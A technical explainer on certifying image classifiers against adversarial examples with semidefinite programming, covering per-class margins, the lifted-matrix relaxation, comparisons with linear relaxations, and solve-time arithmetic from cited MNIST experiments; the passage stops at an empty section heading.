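# The cost of certifying neural network robustness with semidefinite programming, class by class

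## Why certifying one input means ruling out every wrong class

An image classifier gives an image one score for each possible class and predicts the class with the highest score. Neural networks do this well on ordinary images, but someone who knows the network can usually change its prediction by altering an ordinary image too slightly for anyone to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), two groups found the effect independently. Battista Biggio and colleagues found it while studying how to evade classifiers on purpose, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues saw it in deep image classifiers and gave it its name.

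A robustness certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input. Researchers turned to proofs because defences without them kept failing. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) mention one defence that attackers broke in five days, and seven from a single 2018 conference that were all broken in one paper. Their method uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, to bound what any attacker could achieve. The bounds are good, but the computation is slow, and each run deals with only one incorrect class. An image from a ten-class dataset has nine incorrect classes to rule out.

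### The margin of a wrong class

For an input x and k possible classes, the network computes its scores in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A last set of weighted sums turns the final layer's values into k scores, f₁(x) to f_k(x). The correct class is denoted y.

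The attacker may replace x with any x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε, the perturbation radius. This limit uses the ℓ∞ norm, one of several ways to measure distance. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, common choices of ε are 0.1 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

For a wrong class j, the margin at x′ is its score minus the score of the correct class, and the worst-case margin is the largest value the attacker can reach:

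m_j = max over allowed x′ of [ f_j(x′) − f_y(x′) ]

If m_j is negative, no allowed change puts class j ahead of the correct class. Raghunathan and colleagues call a network certifiably robust on an input when this holds for every j other than y. Other papers use an equivalent convention, subtracting in the opposite order and minimising, so that a certificate is a positive number.

The requirement "for every j" adds computation because a prediction goes wrong as soon as any one class scores higher than the correct one. Robustness is therefore equivalent to k−1 separate statements, one for each wrong class, all of which must hold. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) state this as a proposition in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, and say that it is straightforward but that they had never seen it stated. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial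 Distillation* (2026) gives the same condition in vector form, with one score difference for each wrong class.

Certifying one image means solving 9 problems on MNIST or CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100, and 999 on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The problems for one image share the network, the input and the radius, and differ only in which score difference they maximise. The attacker's best change to the input may differ from class to class, so solving the problem for one class does not solve it for the others.

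### Why the runner-up is not enough

It is tempting to test only the class with the second-highest score, on the grounds that if the closest competitor cannot win, nobody can. This is wrong, and a small example with invented numbers shows why. Take four classes, A to D, with A correct, and an input of two pixels that the attacker can shift by δ₁ and δ₂, each between −0.1 and 0.1. Let the scores be:

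- A: 5 + 10δ₁
- B: 4 + 10δ₁ + 3δ₂
- C: 2.5 − 20δ₁
- D: 1 + 5δ₂

| Wrong class | Score before the attack | Margin against A | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4.0 | −1 + 3δ₂ | −0.7 |
| C | 2.5 | −2.5 − 30δ₁ | +0.5 |
| D | 1.0 | −4 − 10δ₁ + 5δ₂ | −2.5 |

B is the runner-up, but it is harmless because the first pixel changes the scores of A and B by the same amount. C starts with a much lower score, but the same pixel raises C's score when it lowers A's. At δ₁ = −0.1, A scores 4 and C scores 4.5, so the network predicts C. Testing B alone would have certified an input that is not robust.

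Whether an attacker can make a wrong class win depends on the starting gap between the scores and how fast the attacker can close it. The scores on the clean image show only the gap. Wan and colleagues point out that ranking the classes by these scores can therefore mislead, because it ignores the radius. In this example each margin is linear, so the worst case is easy to read off. In a real network, ReLUs switch on and off inside the allowed region, and finding the worst case becomes a hard optimisation problem for each class.

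*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) lists the bounds for all nine wrong classes of a handwritten 8 under two versions of the semidefinite program, one of which leaves out some constraints. The reduced version gave safe, negative bounds for eight classes but +0.0355 for class 2. Certification requires all nine bounds to be negative, so the reduced version did not certify the image. The full version lowered the class 2 bound to −0.1793 and certified it. The order of the other classes also changed, with class 3 having the fifth-highest bound under the reduced version and the second-highest under the full one.

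Checking only the runner-up is enough when a single number L, the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast every score can change as the input moves. Because the limit is the same for every wrong class, the class with the smallest gap sets the certified radius. Brau and colleagues give this radius for per-pixel changes as the gap to the runner-up divided by 2L, which takes one evaluation of the network to compute. The result is pessimistic because it treats every score as if it could change as fast as the fastest one. In the example above, no score changes faster than 20 per unit of perturbation, so the gap of 1 between A and B certifies a radius of 1/40, or 0.025. The true safe radius is 2.5/30, about 0.083, where C draws level with A. The certificate is less pessimistic for networks built and trained to have a small L, but for an ordinary network it tends to be too small to use.

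### One attack refutes, every class is needed to prove

One adversarial example towards any wrong class is enough to show that an input is not robust, and anybody can check it by running the network once. Proving that the input is robust takes much more work, because it requires ruling out adversarial examples towards all k−1 wrong classes.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of an annual competition for verification tools. Benchmark authors encode a robustness question as a disjunction: does some allowed input exist for which wrong class 1 wins, or wrong class 2, or wrong class 3, and so on? One such input is enough to show a violation, so certifying robustness requires ruling out every class in the list. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation,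 because it can produce the offending input and the organisers can run it.

Wan and colleagues' procedure likewise goes through the wrong classes one by one and stops at the first adversarial example. It returns "robust" only after every class has passed. If the test for some class ends without a proof or an attack, the procedure still searches the remaining classes for an attack, and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

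Every certified input requires a separate semidefinite program for each wrong class. A fragile image may need only one, because the check can stop at the first class it fails to rule out. This is why Maleki and Adibi speak of "up to nine" classes per MNIST image. If 88 of 100 images are certified, those 88 alone require 792 programs.

More classes also make the certificate harder to get. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* that the quantity to certify is the worst case over all the classes, so adding classes can only make it worse. A faster method will not remove this difficulty, because it is part of the problem being solved.

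A weaker option is to certify only that the input won't be misclassified as one chosen class. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) treats this as a property in its own right, useful when computing resources are short. It might be the right property if one mistake is far worse than the others, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays correct.

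### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to establish robustness. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), calls a verifier complete if its failure to verify an input guarantees that an adversarial example exists. A complete verifier determines the sign of each margin m_j exactly. Every ReLU that the attacker can switch on or off doubles the number of cases to check, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Guy Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete for ReLU networks, so an exact algorithm that is always fast is unlikely to exist.

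Complete verifiers have improved a lot, but they still run out of time. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, on six networks trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, it certified 66.04% of the images for one network and left 6.58% undecided. For a wider version of the same network, it certified 60.28% and left 14.33% undecided. The wider network appears less robust, but this is uncertain because its undecided share is more than twice the difference between the two certified shares.

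An incomplete verifier replaces the exact problem with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the real network can do and some things it cannot. The maximum over this larger set is a bound L_j that is never below m_j. If L_j is negative, so is m_j, and class j is ruled out. If L_j is zero or positive, the result is inconclusive, because either an attack exists or the relaxation is too loose. The tighter program proved that the +0.0355 for the handwritten 8 was an artefact of a loose relaxation.

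The semidefinite method is incomplete in this sense. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the network instead of exponentially, though it can still be very long. Li and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true safe radius on every network. The need to rule out every wrong class makes looseness more harmful, because one bound that is too loose among the k−1 is enough to lose the certificate.

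### Verified accuracy, and the attack that bounds it from above

Researchers judge a whole network by its verified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds a certificate. Correctness is a separate requirement because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and Brau and colleagues warn that a stable prediction can be wrong. An incomplete verifier misses some robust inputs, so verified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

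Attacking the network, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), gives an upper bound on the fraction of inputs that are robust. Starting from the image or a random point near it, PGD repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, and after each step moves any pixel outside the allowed range back into it. If PGD finds an adversarial example for 10% of the inputs, at most 90% can be robust. If it finds none for a given input, a better attack still might. PGD also saves work, because no verifier can certify an input for which PGD has already found an adversarial example. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), which combines semidefinite bounds with faster methods, explains that its bounds therefore need to be tight only where the attack fails.

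Raghunathan and colleagues applied both bounds to 1,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1, on three networks trained in different ways. They also ran a linear program, a relaxation that needs less computation and treats each ReLU separately.

| How the network was trained | PGD succeeds | Semidefinite program fails to certify | Linear program fails to certify | True robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
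| With a penalty on its gradients | 15% | 20% | 97% | 80% and 85% |
| Against the linear relaxation | 18% | 20% | 22% | 80% and 82% |
| On PGD adversarial examples | 9% | 18% | 100% | 82% and 91% |

The linear program is nearly as good as the semidefinite one on the network trained to suit the linear program, but close to useless on the other two. Semidefinite programming is worth the extra computation because it gives usable results on networks that were trained without regard to it.

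On the third network, 9% of the images are neither certified nor successfully attacked. Some of them may well fall to stronger attacks, since after the PGD attack the correct class led its nearest competitor by only 1.2 on average on images without a certificate, compared with 4.5 on those with one. When Maleki and Adibi ran the semidefinite program on the first two networks, it certified 88% of the inputs on each, while PGD succeeded on 10% and 12% respectively. The two bounds therefore meet at 88% for the second network, so the true robust accuracy on those inputs is known exactly.

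Each certified image took one semidefinite program per wrong class, at about 35 minutes per class on Maleki and Adibi's machine. Readers can easily miss this multiplier in published timings. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026), for example, reports a timing experiment that fixes the wrong class to 5, on MNIST images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. A full certificate for one of those images would also have to rule out the other wrong classes. Boyer and colleagues object that looping over all the classes becomes unworkable on datasets with hundreds or thousands of them, and propose a single program that covers them all. The question is therefore how much computation the k−1 tests require when each is a semidefinite program, and how much of it one can avoid without giving up the proof.

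## The semidefinite program solved for one wrong class

The program of Raghunathan and colleagues takes one image, one radius and one wrong class j, and computes an upper bound L_j on the true worst-case margin m_j. A network with a single hidden layer is the easiest case to follow. It multiplies the pixel vector x by a weight matrix W to get the weighted sums Wx, and its hidden neurons take the values z = ReLU(Wx). Each class has its own vector of output weights, w_j for the wrong class and w_y for the correct one, so the margin is cᵀz, a weighted sum of the neuron values with c = w_j − w_y. Real networks also add a constant, the bias, to each weighted sum, but the formulas below omit biases because they don't change the reasoning.

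If z depended linearly on x, maximising cᵀz would be easy. The ReLU is the only obstacle, and the construction begins by rewriting it.

### From the network to quadratic constraints

Take one neuron with weighted sum s and output z. The statement z = max(s, 0) is equivalent to three conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z(z − s) = 0

The equation leaves two possible values for z, 0 and s, and the inequalities exclude the smaller one. For example, z ≥ s excludes 0 when s = 3, and z ≥ 0 excludes −2 when s = −2.

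The limits on the pixels can take a similar form. A pixel x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which multiplies out to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. For a pixel of brightness 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, this is x² ≤ x − 0.24. This form replaces two simpler inequalities because it puts an upper bound on x², which the next step requires.

Maximising cᵀz under these constraints is the original problem in new notation. It is still just as hard, because the points that satisfy z(z − s) = 0 do not form a convex set. The midpoint between two such points usually violates this equation.

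### The lifted matrix

The way out is to treat every product of two values as a variable of its own. Put the number 1, all the pixels and all the neuron values into one long vector v, and let P = vvᵀ. This lifted matrix holds each value and each product of two values. For one pixel and one neuron it is

| | 1 | x | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | x | z |
| **x** | x | x² | xz |
| **z** | z | xz | z² |

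P[x] is the entry that stands for x, P[xz] is the entry for xz, and so on. The quadratic constraints are linear in these entries. The table below lists all of these constraints and the number of each kind for a 784-500-10 network, which has 784 pixels, 500 hidden neurons and 10 scores.

| Condition in the network | Constraint on P | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron values are not negative | P[z] ≥ 0 | 500 |
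| Neuron values are at least their weighted sums | P[z] ≥ W P[x] | 500 |
| Each neuron equals 0 or its weighted sum | P[z_i²] = Σ_k W_ik P[x_k z_i] | 500 |
| Each pixel stays within its limits | P[x_k²] ≤ (l_k + u_k) P[x_k] − l_k u_k | 784 |
| The constant is 1 | P[1] = 1 | 1 |

The objective is to maximise cᵀP[z]. One more condition has to tie the entries of P together, since otherwise P[xz] would be unrelated to P[x] and P[z]. A matrix of the form vvᵀ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, and it has no negative eigenvalues. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that the lifted problem with both requirements is equivalent to the original. Only the rank requirement is non-convex. Raghunathan and colleagues drop it and keep the eigenvalue requirement, written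 P ⪰ 0, which leaves a semidefinite program.

Applied to the constant and one pixel, the eigenvalue condition requires P[x²] ≥ P[x]². Together with the upper bound on P[x²], this keeps P[x] between l and u. The condition also applies to every larger group of pixels and neurons at once, which accounts for much of the method's accuracy.

### Why the optimum is a safe bound

Each image the attacker may use gives a matrix vvᵀ, formed from the values in a run of the network on that image. This matrix satisfies every constraint, and its objective value is the true margin for that image. The feasible set therefore contains a matrix for every real attack, along with some matrices that no attack produces, so the maximum of the objective over this set, L_j, is at least m_j.

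Averages of such matrices are also feasible, but they don't loosen the bound, because the average of several margins cannot exceed the largest. Any looseness comes from feasible matrices that are not such averages. If the optimal matrix has rank one, the bound is exact. Anderson and colleagues note that this matrix then factors into an input and its neuron values, which solve the original problem. If the optimum is positive, that input is an adversarial example.

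The proof requires the maximum, L_j, or an upper bound on it. If a solver stops early while maximising, its value is below L_j and might also be below m_j, which could wrongly rule out a class that can win. The dual problem avoids this by assigning a penalty to violating each constraint and searching for the penalties that give the lowest upper bound. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that every permitted set of penalties gives a valid upper bound, so a solver can stop as soon as the bound is negative. The paper also proves that the best bound from its dual equals the optimum of the 2018 program.

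### The size of the program

For the 784-500-10 network, P has 1 + 784 + 500 = 1,285 rows and columns. The ten scores add no rows or columns because they enter only through c. Because P is symmetric, it has 1,285 × 1,286 / 2 = 826,255 distinct entries. The attacker controls only 784 numbers, so the lift multiplies the number of unknowns by about a thousand. The constraints in the table total 2,285.

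The entries include 392,000 pixel–neuron products, 307,720 pixel–pixel products and 125,250 neuron–neuron products. The 431,686 products of two different pixels or two different neurons make up more than half the matrix. They appear in none of the 2,285 linear constraints, so only the eigenvalue condition restricts them.

A deeper network needs the same three ReLU constraints for each layer, with the previous layer's values in place of the pixels. The size of P depends on the total number of neurons, not the number of layers. The four-layer network that Raghunathan and colleagues tested has 200, 100 and 50 hidden neurons, so its matrix has 1,135 rows, slightly fewer than the one above. Doubling the number of pixels and neurons roughly quadruples the number of entries in P.

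### Why a linear program is not enough

A linear program needs no matrix and replaces each ReLU with a triangle defined by z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, and the requirement that z be no higher than the line joining the ReLU's values at the smallest and largest possible s. For a single neuron, the triangle is the tightest convex shape containing the ReLU's graph, and it can be tighter than the semidefinite program's relaxation.

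To see this, it helps to know that a matrix without negative eigenvalues is a table of dot products between vectors. In P there is one vector for the constant, of length 1, and one for each pixel and neuron. P[z] measures how far the neuron's vector reaches along the constant's vector, and P[z²] is its squared length. The equation P[z²] = P[sz] means that the vectors for z and z − s are at right angles, which puts z on a sphere with s as its diameter. The furthest such a point can reach is

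P[z] ≤ ( P[s] + √P[s²] ) / 2

Suppose the neuron copies a pixel, so that s lies between −1 and 3. At s = 0 the true output is 0. The triangle allows outputs up to 0.75, and the semidefinite program allows outputs up to √3/2, about 0.87.

With two neurons, the order reverses. Raghunathan and colleagues take two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between −ε and ε, and maximize z₁ + z₂, where z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true maximum is 2ε. Each weighted sum can range from −2ε to 2ε, so at x₁ = ε and x₂ = 0 the linear program allows each neuron to reach 1.5ε, for a total of 3ε. This total is too high because the linear program bounds each neuron separately.

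In the semidefinite program, the lifted squares of the two neurons' weighted sums add up to 2P[x₁²] + 2P[x₂²], which is at most 4ε², so a larger square for one neuron leaves less for the other. The triangles in effect allow each square to reach 4ε². Splitting 4ε² equally and applying the formula above gives each neuron at most (1 + √2)ε/2, or about 1.21ε. The total is about 2.41ε, so in this example the semidefinite program removes nearly 60% of the linear program's error.

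The advantage grows with the number of neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for a layer of m neurons and d inputs. Each weight is randomly +1 or −1, each input lies between −1 and 1, and the objective is the sum of the neurons' outputs. When every input is zero, every neuron actually outputs 0. But each weighted sum can range from −d to d over the allowed inputs, so the triangle relaxation allows each neuron to output d/2, and the linear program's optimum is at least md/2.

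The semidefinite optimum is, with overwhelming probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. The proof bounds all the neurons together, using the sum T of their lifted squares. The ReLU equations and the eigenvalue condition give T ≤ ‖W‖ · √d · √T, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. So √T is at most ‖W‖√d, and the objective is at most √m · ‖W‖√d. If all the neurons had identical weights, ‖W‖ would be √(md) and the bound would be no better than md. Random rows point in different directions, so no input can align with all of them, and ‖W‖ is only about √m + √d. With 784 inputs and 500 neurons, the linear optimum is at least 196,000 and the semidefinite optimum is at most about 31,500. Trained weights are not random, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the gap on a real network.

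### Accuracy on trained networks

The gap was also large on real networks. In the 2018 tests on MNIST, the semidefinite program left at most a fifth of the images uncertified on each of the three networks, and the linear program came close to that on only one. An older certificate, which bounds how steep the network can be anywhere in the input space, left 35% uncertified on the network trained for it and 93% on the network trained for the linear program. These results are dated and come from small, fully connected networks, and each semidefinite computation took about 25 minutes on average.

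Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the linear program's failures to ReLUs that can switch on or off within the allowed region, because its triangle relaxation is exact for all the others. Training a network for the linear relaxation left it with fewer such neurons. On a typical image, 20% of its hidden neurons could switch, compared with 75% in a network trained with a penalty on its gradients.

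Later comparisons also found that the semidefinite relaxation certifies more images than the linear one. Dathathri and colleagues tested convolutional networks trained only on adversarial examples. Verified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1 was 1% with linear relaxations and 88% with the semidefinite one, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it was 6% and 40%. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) returned to the 500-neuron design with the gradient penalty. The semidefinite program certified 86.15% of MNIST images and the linear one 12.31%, with an upper bound of 90% from PGD. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 130 images, so the choice of images may partly explain the difference from the 80% certified in 2018.

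Even an exact solution of the linear relaxation would not close the gap. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the exact optimum of the best relaxation that replaces each activation function separately. The smallest perturbation with which a PGD attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius this relaxation could certify. The semidefinite program lies outside the family they studied, and so do some linear methods. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes stronger linear inequalities for single neurons that get past this limit without considering neurons jointly.

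According to Maleki and colleagues, the semidefinite bound is guaranteed to be at least as good as the linear program's only if both programs use the same bounds on the neurons and the semidefinite program includes the linear program's constraints. The 2018 version omits the triangle's upper line, so its bound can be worse even for a single neuron. Boyer and colleagues include that line.

### Where the relaxation is loose

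In the dot-product picture, a real input corresponds to vectors that all lie along the constant's vector, and the relaxation becomes loose when they tilt away from it. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, worked out when this happens for the related problem of finding the smallest input change that brings the hidden layer's output within distance ρ of a chosen target. For one neuron with target 1 and starting input −1, the relaxation is exact except when ρ lies between 0.5 and 1. It is also exact for a single hidden layer under fairly mild conditions, but usually loose for several layers.

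In Zhang's experiments on a convolutional network for MNIST, the solution likewise always had rank one when the problem involved only the first layer, and never did when it involved two or more. According to the theory, applying a ReLU to a number a second time generally makes the relaxation looser, even though it doesn't change the result. The second layer replaces a constraint shaped like a ball with one shaped like a hyperbola, which a tilted vector can satisfy with almost no increase in the objective.

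A relaxation that is exact for one layer may not be exact for the margin program. In the two-neuron example, which has a single hidden layer, the bound is 2.41ε and the true value is 2ε. A loose bound still rules out its class if it is negative, which is how a relaxation that is almost never exact on the four-layer network could certify 82% of the images.

Raghunathan and colleagues reduce the looseness in deeper networks by capping hidden neurons in the same way as pixels. They compute bounds for each neuron with interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest possible contribution from each input to get the lower bound and the largest to get the upper bound. These bounds then cap the lifted squares, which keeps the vectors short and close to the axis. Without the caps on the hidden layers, the program failed to certify more than 90% of the images.

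Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that removing the bounds on hidden layers loosened the optimum only a little, and that keeping them made the programs for deep networks unsolvable. Standard solvers rely on there being a feasible matrix whose eigenvalues are all strictly positive. With more layers, the smallest eigenvalue of every feasible matrix shrinks towards zero. A single neuron that is always off forces it to zero, and fast preliminary checks do not find all such neurons. On MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, their solver solved 98% of the 2,018 programs at eight layers, 14% at ten and none at twelve. Without the hidden-layer bounds, it solved all of them at twelve layers and 66% at sixteen.

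The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Ueda and colleagues measured the change in the optimum on very narrow networks, and only where every method they compared had converged. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues counted certificates on a network with up to 200 neurons per layer. Their count is more relevant to certifying a wide network of moderate depth, so the bounds are worth keeping there. But past about ten layers, a program that includes the bounds may give no answer.

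### What the nine programs share

The wrong class j appears only in the objective vector c = w_j − w_y. The ReLU constraints depend on the network's weights, the pixel constraints depend on the image and the radius, and the bounds on hidden neurons depend on all three. Including biases adds a constant, b_j − b_y, to the objective, but the constraints still don't depend on j, as the version written out by Boyer and colleagues shows. For the 784-500-10 network, the nine programs have the same 826,255 unknowns and the same 2,285 linear constraints, and differ only in 500 objective coefficients and a constant.

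Each of the nine programs measures how far the same convex set extends in a different direction. Anderson and colleagues describe certification this way for any set of safe outputs with flat sides, where each side gives one row of a matrix and one optimisation problem. They analyse a single row because the same method applies to the others.

If a solver treats the nine programs as unrelated, it searches the same set nine times, even though each search gives information about the other programs. The optimal matrix for class 2 is feasible for class 3. If it gives class 3 a positive margin, then L₃ is also positive, and the program cannot certify class 3 however long it runs. In the dual of Dathathri and colleagues, the dual variables found for class 2 are also feasible for class 3 and give a valid upper bound on its margin. If that bound is negative, class 3 is certified and needs no program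 of its own. The bound may be loose, because the best dual variables depend on the direction.

Part of the program can even be reused for a new image, because the weights stay the same and only the limits on pixels and neurons change. Some refinements, however, do not allow sharing between classes. Maleki and colleagues, for example, build a smaller program that keeps only the products most relevant to the margin in question, and they select those products again for each image and each wrong class.

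## How the solve times for single classes add up

The time needed to check one image is the sum of the solve times for the wrong classes that the verifier visits:

T = sum of t_j over the visited classes j

Here t_j is the time it takes to solve the semidefinite program for wrong class j. The sum can leave out the time for running the network and computing bounds on its neurons, because both are very short compared with the time for solving a semidefinite program.

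To certify an image, the verifier must solve all k−1 programs, one for each incorrect class. It solves none if the image is misclassified. For any other image, it can stop at the first class with a bound of zero or more.

The programs for one image have the same unknowns and constraints, so it is reasonable to assume at first that each takes the same time t to solve. Certifying an image then takes (k−1)t, and the time spent on an image that fails depends on how early a failing class comes up.

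### How soon a failed image stops

Suppose that f of the k−1 wrong classes fail and that the verifier takes the classes in random order. The f failing classes divide the k−1−f passing ones into f+1 groups: one before the first failure, one after the last, and the rest in between. In a random order all the groups have the same average size, (k−1−f)/(f+1). The verifier solves the programs in the first group and then one more, which fails, so the average number of solves is

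(k−1−f)/(f+1) + 1 = k/(f+1)

| Failing classes | Average solves with 10 classes | With 100 classes | With 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 33 | 333 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

If the classes are checked in random order and only one fails, stopping at the first failure saves about half the work. With f failing classes, each passing class has a 1/(f+1) chance of coming before the first failure, so it adds that fraction of its own solve time to the average total, even if solve times differ.

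Failed images often have more than one failing class. For a set of handwritten 8s at a radius of 0.2, Maleki and Adibi list how many images the semidefinite program certifies against each wrong class. The shares range from 67% to 89%, which leaves an average of two failing classes per image. That average includes images with no failing class, so the images that failed had at least two each on average.

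Stopping at the first failure makes sense for counting certificates but not for finding out whether an attack exists, because a non-negative bound may only mean that the relaxation is loose. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) keeps the rule from Wan and colleagues' earlier procedure, which moves on to the next class after an inconclusive result. Under that rule, a semidefinite program on its own would hardly ever end the search early.

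### Trying the most dangerous class first

The verifier can easily improve on a random order by running a PGD attack towards each wrong class before solving any semidefinite program, and recording the highest margin each attack reaches. If no attack succeeds, the verifier works through the classes in order of these margins, starting with the highest.

Dathathri and colleagues ran such an attack for every image and every wrong class to get a lower bound to compare with the semidefinite upper bound. On 100 random images from each dataset, the two bounds for the most dangerous class were close, which is a good reason to trust the attack's ranking. But the ranking isn't guaranteed, because a class with an especially loose relaxation can fail certification even if the attack didn't come close to making the network predict that class.

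Guo and colleagues order the classes without running an attack. They write each neuron's value as a formula in the pixel values, then estimate from the resulting output ranges which class is most likely to overtake the correct one. The formulas track when two neurons depend on the same pixels, which bare intervals don't. In a small example in the paper, bare intervals give an output range of −5 to 7, and formulas narrow it to −1 to 3. Adding this ordering to four existing verifiers, none of them semidefinite, made them up to about 200 times faster.

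If every solve takes the same time, checking the classes in a better order can at best reduce nine semidefinite solves to one, and only on images that fail certification. The larger speedups that Guo and colleagues report come at least partly from splitting a single search over all wrong classes into smaller searches, one per class. The semidefinite method can't gain from that split because it already handles each class separately.

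On a certified image the order makes no difference. If a is the share of images that get a certificate, u the share that fail, and s the average number of solves for a failed image, the average number of solves per image is

a(k−1) + u·s

A perfect order reduces s to 1 and leaves the first term alone. The more robust the network, the less there is to save.

Early stopping also doesn't help when the goal is to find how close the nearest wrong class comes to winning, which is given by the highest of the k−1 bounds. After one class has failed, another may have an even higher bound, so the verifier needs all of them unless a faster method rules out a class first.

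### About 35 minutes per class

Maleki and Adibi's average of about 35 minutes per wrong class is for MNIST images and a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. They used MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver, on a 6-core CPU. The table shows the times they list for each class in four cases, in minutes rounded to one decimal place.

| Wrong class | A 3, radius 0.1 | An 8, radius 0.1 | A 0, radius 0.1 | An 8, radius 0.2 |
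|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.8 | 37.1 | – | 37.0 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 42.4 | 37.1 | 38.7 (fails) |
| 3 | – | 39.4 | 39.1 | 37.0 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 34.8 | 94.4 |
| 5 | 38.1 | 33.7 | 44.6 | 31.6 |
| 6 | 34.9 | 37.2 | 38.6 | 33.4 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 34.4 |
| 8 | 32.2 | – | 36.9 | – |
| 9 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 42.7 | 38.2 |
| **Total** | **315** | **338** | **345** | **385** |

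The image of the 3 took 315 minutes, or five and a quarter hours, to certify. The paper labels this image's column as seconds, but that must be a mistake. The columns for the other three cases have numbers of the same size labeled as minutes, and the paper's average for a whole image at this radius is 329 minutes. Another set of timings really is in seconds, with entries of around 2,500 seconds, or a little over 40 minutes, per class.

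That set covers the handwritten 8s at a radius of 0.2. The average time ranges from 2,401 seconds for class 6 to 2,574 for class 9, a difference of 7%. Times for any one class also vary little from image to image, with standard deviations of 53 to 127 seconds. The assumption of equal solve times is therefore close to correct on this network. The nine averages add up to 373 minutes. The program that fails in the last column ran for 38.7 minutes, about as long as its neighbours, so a failing class takes no less time than a passing one.

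In the original paper, Raghunathan and colleagues report an average time on a 4-core CPU of 25 minutes "per example", which could mean per class or per image. If it meant per image, each class would have taken less than three minutes. Maleki and Adibi needed more than ten times as long as that for the same program on a network of the same design, with the same solver and two more cores. The figure is therefore more likely per class. If so, certifying an image in 2018 would have taken about 225 minutes. Dathathri and colleagues repeat the figure as 25 minutes per "instance", which is also ambiguous.

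### An image that fails on one class

The 8 at radius 0.2 is probably the same image as the 8 at radius 0.1, although this isn't stated in the paper. Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the bound for every class by a similar amount, between 0.39 and 0.47. The image is certified at 0.1 after 338 minutes, but not at 0.2, because the bound for class 2 is +0.264.

Maleki and Adibi ran all nine programs anyway, which makes it possible to compare the cost of different rules:

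| Rule | Programs solved | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Solve every class | 9 | 385 |
| Stop at the first failure, random order | 5 on average | 212 on average |
| Stop at the first failure, numerical order | 3 | 116 |
| Stop at the first failure, class 2 first | 1 | 39 |

Numerical order does well here only because the failing class is 2. If it were class 9, the verifier would have solved the problem for every class. There was a reason to choose class 2 first, because it already had the highest bound at the smaller radius. Classes 3 and 1 also stayed second and third, so someone testing a network at several radii can reuse the order from the previous radius.

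Class 3 nearly failed as well. Its bound at 0.2 is −0.00028, which counts as a pass, but that result depends on the solver being accurate to the fourth decimal place.

Class 4 took 94 minutes, nearly a quarter of the total for the image, while the other eight classes averaged 36. Its bound, −0.107, does not look unusual. A reduced version of the program took an ordinary 16 minutes on the same class, so the class itself does not seem especially hard. The solver may have converged slowly, or something else may have been running on the machine. This one slow solve added almost an hour, and certifying an image takes nine solves, any of which could be slow in the same way. Trying class 2 first, or going in numerical order, would have avoided the slow solve here.

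### Averages over many images

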